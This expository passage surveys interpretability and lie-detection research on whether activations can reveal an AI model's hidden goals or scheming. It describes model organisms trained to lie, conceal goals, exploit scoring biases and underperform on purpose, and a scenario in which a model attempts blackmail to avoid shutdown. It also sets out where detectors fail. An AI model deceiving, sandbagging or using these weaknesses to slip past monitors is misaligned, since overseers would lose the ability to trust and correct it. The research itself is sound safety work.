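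An oracle answers in sentences, which can express a whole attitude. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies a problem with testing oracles. An oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. If a user asks a model for help with a burglary, an oracle that has reconstructed the request could report that the user has criminal intentions, even if the model never drew that conclusion.

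An oracle can also miss information that is in an activation, so a model may have a goal that the oracle doesn't mention. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes the information in an activation from the oracle's ability to put it into words, and describes oracles with blind spots for specific concepts.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) remove the need for questions. They train two language models together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and needs no labels. The descriptions became more informative as training continued.

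Running this on one activation after another would produce something much like a log in prose. But the reward depends on how well the second model rebuilds the activation, so a false description that helps it do so would get as much reward as a true one.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, avoids a trained describer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated how a small change in an activation at each layer would affect the model's final-layer activations, at that token and at later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. For an activation h, the lens calculates

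word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here W is the matrix the model uses to turn a final activation into scores for possible next tokens. The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The highest-scoring words are those the activation, on average, makes the model more likely to say now or later.

The lens can pick up reasoning that the model never writes down. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. At one token in the copied sentence, the lens's top words changed from "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones.

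Interventions show that the model uses at least some of what the lens reads. When the researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport, it answered "Soccer". After they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", it answered "Rugby".

The lens also detected signs of a hidden goal. Researchers had trained a model organism to believe that the systems scoring its answers had certain biases, and to exploit those biases while hiding this from users. When it began to answer ordinary requests, such as multiplying 17 by 23, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words. They never appeared in a version without the hidden goal. This result is useful for screening, but the two words don't show whether the model believes that the scoring is biased or wants to exploit the bias, and this model was trained to do both.

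Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows which concepts are present but not how they fit together. The lens can also miss concepts that have no single-token name. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude can recall simple facts without the representations the lens reads. The lens may therefore miss the kind of factual belief that truth probes are meant to detect.

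Oracles and natural language autoencoders can express relations between concepts, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that they are more likely than the lens to produce descriptions with no basis in the activations. The lens gives only a list of words. A thought log would need whole propositions, each paired with the right attitude, and none of these tools reliably provides that.

### Whether there is one right log

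Chalmers uses "models" and "goals" in a broad sense that covers even a thermostat, so he can also answer critics who say that AI systems have no minds and therefore no attitudes to log. This broad sense doesn't guarantee that a system has a stable attitude to record, though. If a model's answer changes with the wording of a question, Chalmers thinks the model may be making different judgments at different times. He compares this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, where a person has no definite belief either way.

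Another objection is that the content of a system's beliefs depends on its environment. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. A person on Earth and her double on that planet could be in the same internal state, yet her belief about what she calls "water" would be about H₂O and her double's would be about XYZ. If that is right, activations alone don't determine what a model believes.

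Chalmers replies that the logging system could also take in facts about the environment, or record only the part of the content that depends on internal states. It could also write "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". That description seems sufficient for safety, because if the log showed that a model planned to poison the clear liquid around here, its developers would know enough to intervene.

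A harder objection is that several incompatible sets of attitudes may fit the evidence equally well. A 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, applies this argument from W. V. O. Quine and Davidson to thought logging. On their view, a system's attitudes are whatever best makes sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. If several interpretations do this equally well, there is no single correct log, and the entries depend partly on the interpreter's choices.

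Decision theory provides a simple example. Suppose one person has a credence of 1/2 in rain. Another has a credence of 1/3 but cares twice as much about whatever happens if it rains. Let r be the first person's utility for some option if it rains, and d the utility if it stays dry. Their expected utilities for that option are:

- First person: ½r + ½d
- Second person: ⅓(2r) + ⅔d = ⅔r + ⅔d

The second total is always 4/3 of the first, so both people rank all their options in the same order. They will make the same choices about umbrellas, picnics and bets on the weather, so behaviour alone can't show which pair of credences and desires someone has.

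Internal evidence can rule out some rival interpretations. Gurnee and colleagues put Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company, where it learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. It might have refused because it thought blackmail was wrong, or because it believed the scenario was a test. When the researchers suppressed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, which the model's original behaviour could not have shown.

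The objection has more force against logged goals than against logged beliefs. If an internal quantity rises and falls with the evidence for rain, that is a reason to count it as a credence, but goals have no similar link to the world. Some of the indeterminacy may still be harmless. If two logs predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, the difference between them doesn't matter for preventing harm. Logs that match only on the behaviour seen so far are more worrying, though more tests could in principle distinguish between them.

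In an online discussion of Chalmers's paper, one critic objected that a log could hide differences that matter for prediction. One network might store the claim "p or q" and look it up when asked. Another might store only p and work out "p or q" from it. Both would get the same log entry, but if further training removed p, the second network might stop accepting "p or q" while the first still accepted it.

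Chalmers's idea of logging mechanisms would help here. He also accepts that algorithmic explanations often predict behaviour better than attitudes such as beliefs and goals do. He defends explanations that cite attitudes on the grounds that people can understand them and that they give the reasons for an action.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for matching internal states to beliefs and desires are too fragile to rely on by themselves. They want researchers to combine these methods with demanding tests of behaviour in many realistic settings. To test the chess log, a researcher could change the position so that moving the queen to f8 no longer wins. If the logged goal and judgment explain the move, the system should then play a different one.

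## Whether a clean reading could rule out scheming

Herrmann and Levinstein call belief measurement "one important tool" for developing safe AI, but say it is not sufficient and not always necessary. For example, some researchers are trying to build systems that don't deceive in the first place. Chalmers holds that safety requires knowing a system's goals as well as its beliefs.

Applying their work to scheming goes beyond these claims. Suppose a developer runs a belief reader on a new model and finds no sign of a hidden goal. How much this should reassure her depends on how likely the belief reader was to detect such a goal if there was one.

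### Finding a hidden goal and ruling one out

Researchers need only one successful reading to find a hidden goal. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an earlier auditing game in which a model had a hidden objective. A team that could inspect the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only send the model messages did not.

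Showing that a model has no hidden goal is much harder, because the reading method must not miss anything important. The model has to represent the goal, or some belief about it, in a form that is active when researchers look, and the method has to detect it. Thought logs are incomplete and probes can track something other than truth, so the method may find nothing even when the model has a hidden goal.

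Deception also takes many forms, and a probe that catches one may miss another. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions and tested them on ten sets of answers from Gemma 2 9B. The best single probe had an average AUROC of 0.72. Choosing the best probe for each set after seeing the results raised the average to 0.80. On one set of lies told under pressure, a standard probe scored 0.37, worse than chance, while a probe trained on instructions about that kind of dishonesty scored 0.70.

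Probes trained on examples from the test sets were nearly perfect on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contained the information, but the researchers needed examples of the right kind of deception to find it, and someone checking a new model for an unknown goal doesn't have those examples.

### Models told to lie and models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, who ran the most relevant experiment, distinguished two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that detectors will be useful alongside other auditing tools, even if they only pick up something correlated with lying. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a 95% probability that it does not believe it has a certain goal. Ruling out scheming requires something like the strong hope to be true.

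They tested four detectors:

- **Chain-of-thought judge:** another language model reads the reasoning and the answer, and rates how likely it is that the answer is a lie.
- **Apollo probe:** a probe trained on activations under honest and deceptive instructions reads the model's answer.
- **Did-You-Lie probe:** researchers ask the model whether it just lied, and a probe reads the activation at its "yes" or "no".
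- **Unrelated questions:** researchers ask 50 yes-or-no questions on other matters, and a classifier looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favours "yes" or "no".

For the first test, Cooney and colleagues chose trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then gave the model a prompt that encouraged either honesty or lying. The 31 models had between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, and all four detectors tended to do better on the more capable ones. The rank correlations between detector accuracy and model capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

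They also trained 13 model organisms to lie, using two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One kind of organism believes every user is a woman. When a user asks for a French translation of a first-person sentence about visiting a bakery, the model reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine word forms. When the user asks whether they are male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny it, then says it has no information. Other organisms invent academic citations or deliberately make mistakes on maths questions in English.

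On these organisms, the three detectors that don't read the chain of thought did much worse. The table shows median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
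| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 shows that it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers. Its balanced accuracy was near chance partly because its threshold was in the wrong place. Cooney and colleagues had set the thresholds so that each of these detectors flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests. A developer could choose a better threshold if she had examples of her model's lies, but then she would already know that it lies.

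The detectors seem to have failed for different reasons. When the researchers gave a model the secret about the user's gender through a prompt instead of training, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored about 0.5, so they apparently can't detect this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that it had failed because training the lie into the model made the lie harder to detect.

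The chain-of-thought judge scored 0.82 on the trained organisms, but the test favoured it because Cooney and colleagues had built the organisms from examples in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, and the judge read that same reasoning. They also didn't instruct the models to keep their lies out of the chain of thought, and a scheming model might do so. A chain of thought can be unfaithful even when the model isn't trying to hide its lies.

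### Proving that a test model is lying

A model that has learned to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it might say so by reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven earlier families of model organisms and couldn't rule out these alternatives for most of them.

Labels in such tests may therefore be wrong. In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues reported that lie detectors performed near chance in many settings of Liars' Bench, their collection of lies that language models were prompted or trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check the labels in one part of it. Its judgments differed from 34% of the labels for supposed lies and 13% of those for honest answers, so some of the detectors' apparent mistakes may have been labeling errors.

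To get better labels, researchers would need to prove that the test model believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues credit this circularity problem to a 2025 paper by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda. Because of it, researchers can test detectors only on lies that some method can already expose, and a capable scheming model may tell lies that no existing method can.

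Such tests can still be informative, because researchers can verify a belief with one method and test a detector that uses another. Cooney and colleagues checked whether their organisms acted on their beliefs in new tasks. Organisms with a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of cases on the older Qwen model and 78% on the newer one, though the tasks never asked about gender directly. The organisms that underperformed at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

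The circularity should make us more sceptical of high scores than of low ones. A detector that does well on lies researchers could verify may do worse on lies they couldn't, but we have little reason to expect a detector that does badly even on the verified lies to do better elsewhere. We also don't know whether a probe can more easily read a belief that shows up in a model's reasoning than one that doesn't.

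Even with perfect labels, a lie detector's test results might not carry over to real use. A capable model might recognise that the detector was being tested and lie more obviously than it otherwise would. Cooney and colleagues know of no study of this problem for lie detectors.

### What a working lie detector could still miss

A scheming model could mislead its developers without saying anything false, as Bronston misled his examiner. Berger tested whether models can mislead this way, using 97 questions that each had an honest answer, a false one, and one that was misleading but not false. One question asks what a hippopotamus eats, and the misleading answer is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras. When told to deceive without lying and shown two examples, Gemma-2-9b chose the misleading answer 74 times, Llama-3.1-8B 67 times, and Mistral-7B only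 22 times.

Berger then trained some truth probes on isolated statements and others on the same statements as answers to questions. The table shows how often each probe flagged each kind of answer.

| Model | Training | Lies flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Isolated statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama | Dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
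| Gemma | Isolated statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma | Dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral | Isolated statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral | Dialogues | 65% | 83% | 19% |

Training probes on dialogues clearly helped them detect misleading answers, even though the training data contained none. Berger suggests that these probes may detect deceptiveness as well as falsity. They may instead respond to evasion, since an answer about predators doesn't say what a hippopotamus eats. A scheming model could give answers that were both true and relevant.

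Berger's more ambitious proposal is to read what the model thinks its listener believes. If the model represents a statement as false and expects its answer to make the listener believe it, a detector could flag the answer even if everything in it is true. This targets deception more directly, but it requires reading two beliefs correctly, one of which is about what the listener will believe.

Role-play raises a different problem, because it can be unclear whose belief a probe reads. A model playing a flat-earther says that the Earth is flat, which agrees with the character's beliefs but contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count this as a lie. They define lying by the assistant's default belief, which is what it consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They give a practical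 reason, that users see the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a character.

The researchers collected 8,916 answers from three models, covering 15 characters such as a conspiracy theorist and a medieval physician. Most of the earlier probes they tested seemed to work on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a prompt to play a character, and every true answer followed the ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could score well just by detecting which prompt was used. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the character prompt, the Did-You-Lie probe's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33, while two other probes stayed near 0.9.

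Some of the probes were apparently tracking whether an answer followed instructions. In one test, the researchers asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on such examples. When von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the instructions called for a wrong answer, their new probe scored 0.98 on the character test with both answers under the same prompt.

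That is an improvement for factual questions, but it relies on knowing the model's default belief. Researchers can learn what a model believes about the shape of the Earth by asking it when it has no reason to lie. A scheming model always has a reason to lie about its own goals, so researchers can't use its consistent answer as the standard.

A model might also pursue a goal without having any belief about it. People sometimes seek approval without realising it, and would sincerely deny it if asked. Cooney and colleagues think it is likely possible to train a model that has bad goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them, even if it is honest. If such a model said it had no hidden goal, it would be mistaken rather than lying, and a perfect lie detector would correctly find no lie. Chalmers's proposal to log goals directly would avoid this problem, but goals are harder to read than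 beliefs.

Cooney and colleagues argue that the most dangerous models may have to be aware of their goals, because they need to follow a coherent plan across many conversations without getting caught. This is a good reason to expect a schemer to have some relevant beliefs, but they might not be the ones a researcher asks about. A model could conceal an action because it expects the developers to object, without representing that it has a hidden goal.

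### How much a silent detector should reassure us

A simple calculation illustrates how much a silent detector is worth. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming. We ask whether it has a hidden goal, and it says no. If it is scheming, this is a lie, and the detector misses a share m of such lies. If it isn't scheming, the detector wrongly raises an alarm 1% of the time. If the detector stays silent, Bayes' rule gives

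Pr(scheming, given silence) = 0.1m / (0.1m + 0.9 × 0.99)

With 1% false alarms, a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 catches 71% of lies and misses 29%, because 0.85 is the average of 0.71 and 0.99. The table also shows the results for the two lower scores.

| Balanced accuracy | Lies caught | Lies missed | Chance of scheming after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 71% | 29% | 3.2% |
| 0.65 | 31% | 69% | 7.2% |
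| 0.50 | 1% | 99% | 10% |

The best result in the table uses a score from models told to lie. The other two scores are closer to what the probes achieved on models trained to lie, and at those scores a clean reading is little or no evidence against scheming. The result also depends on how likely we thought scheming was beforehand. If we started at 30%, a clean reading from even the best detector in the table would leave the probability at 11%. To bring 10% down to 0.1%, a detector would have to catch about 99% of lies.

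Asking more questions may not improve on this much, because the detector's errors on different questions probably aren't independent. If they were, and the detector caught 31% of lies, finding no lie on ten questions would reduce the chance of scheming from 10% to about 0.3%. But if the probe reads the wrong direction for beliefs about goals, it will miss the lie however we phrase the question. In the extreme case, where it gets all ten questions right or all ten wrong, the chance of scheming stays at the 7.2% we get from one question.

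The truth may be somewhere in between. Suppose half of all schemers never trigger the detector, perhaps because they have no belief about their goal, and it catches 62% of the lies told by the rest. It still catches 31% of schemers' lies overall. Even if its other errors are independent, silence on ten questions only lowers the chance of scheming to about 5.8%, because half of the schemers would never trigger it. Adding different methods would help more than asking more questions, provided that they don't miss the same schemers.

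### The best case for belief reading

Researchers questioning a language model have advantages that no police interrogator has with a suspect. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that we have "perfect low-level access" to models, and that each new conversation starts without any memory of the last. A researcher can therefore question a model thousands of times without it learning from earlier questions.

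Knowledge that a model hides also seems to remain readable in its activations. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto 2026) adapts a forensic test in which examiners show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and look for a stronger response to the true one. Dingeto's version compares a model's activations for the possible answers to a multiple-choice question, using a direction derived from questions the model answers correctly when it isn't hiding anything.

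Dingeto told eight models to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. Dingeto's method still identified the right answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.25 for guessing. When training had removed the knowledge instead of hiding it, accuracy fell to the same level as on questions the model had never been able to answer. But training can also teach a model to evade a readout.

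There is also some evidence that the model uses what this method reads, as the use standard requires. When Dingeto pushed the activations for a wrong option along the direction, Gemma-2-9b chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. But these questions had known answers. Researchers could give a model a list of possible hidden goals in the same way, but they don't know whether its activations would distinguish its own goal from the others as they distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

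The trend with capability is also encouraging, because if more capable models represent truth more clearly, detectors may improve as models do, without any new method. But Cooney and colleagues found this trend only for prompted lies. They trained model organisms on just two closely related models, so nobody knows whether the trend holds for trained lies. They suggest training detectors on many different model organisms and reading more than one layer at a time.

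Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on four language models, starting with only the text of the replies and then adding word probabilities and activations, one layer at a time. Most of the benefit came from the first layer they added, the one nearest the output. Adding more layers didn't always help the detectors catch kinds of lies not in the training data, although using larger probes did.

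The weak hope requires much less. An auditor can use a moderately accurate detector to decide which answers to check against the training data, the model's behaviour and other readings of its activations. A false alarm takes some of her time, but a single correct alarm may reveal a goal she would otherwise have missed.
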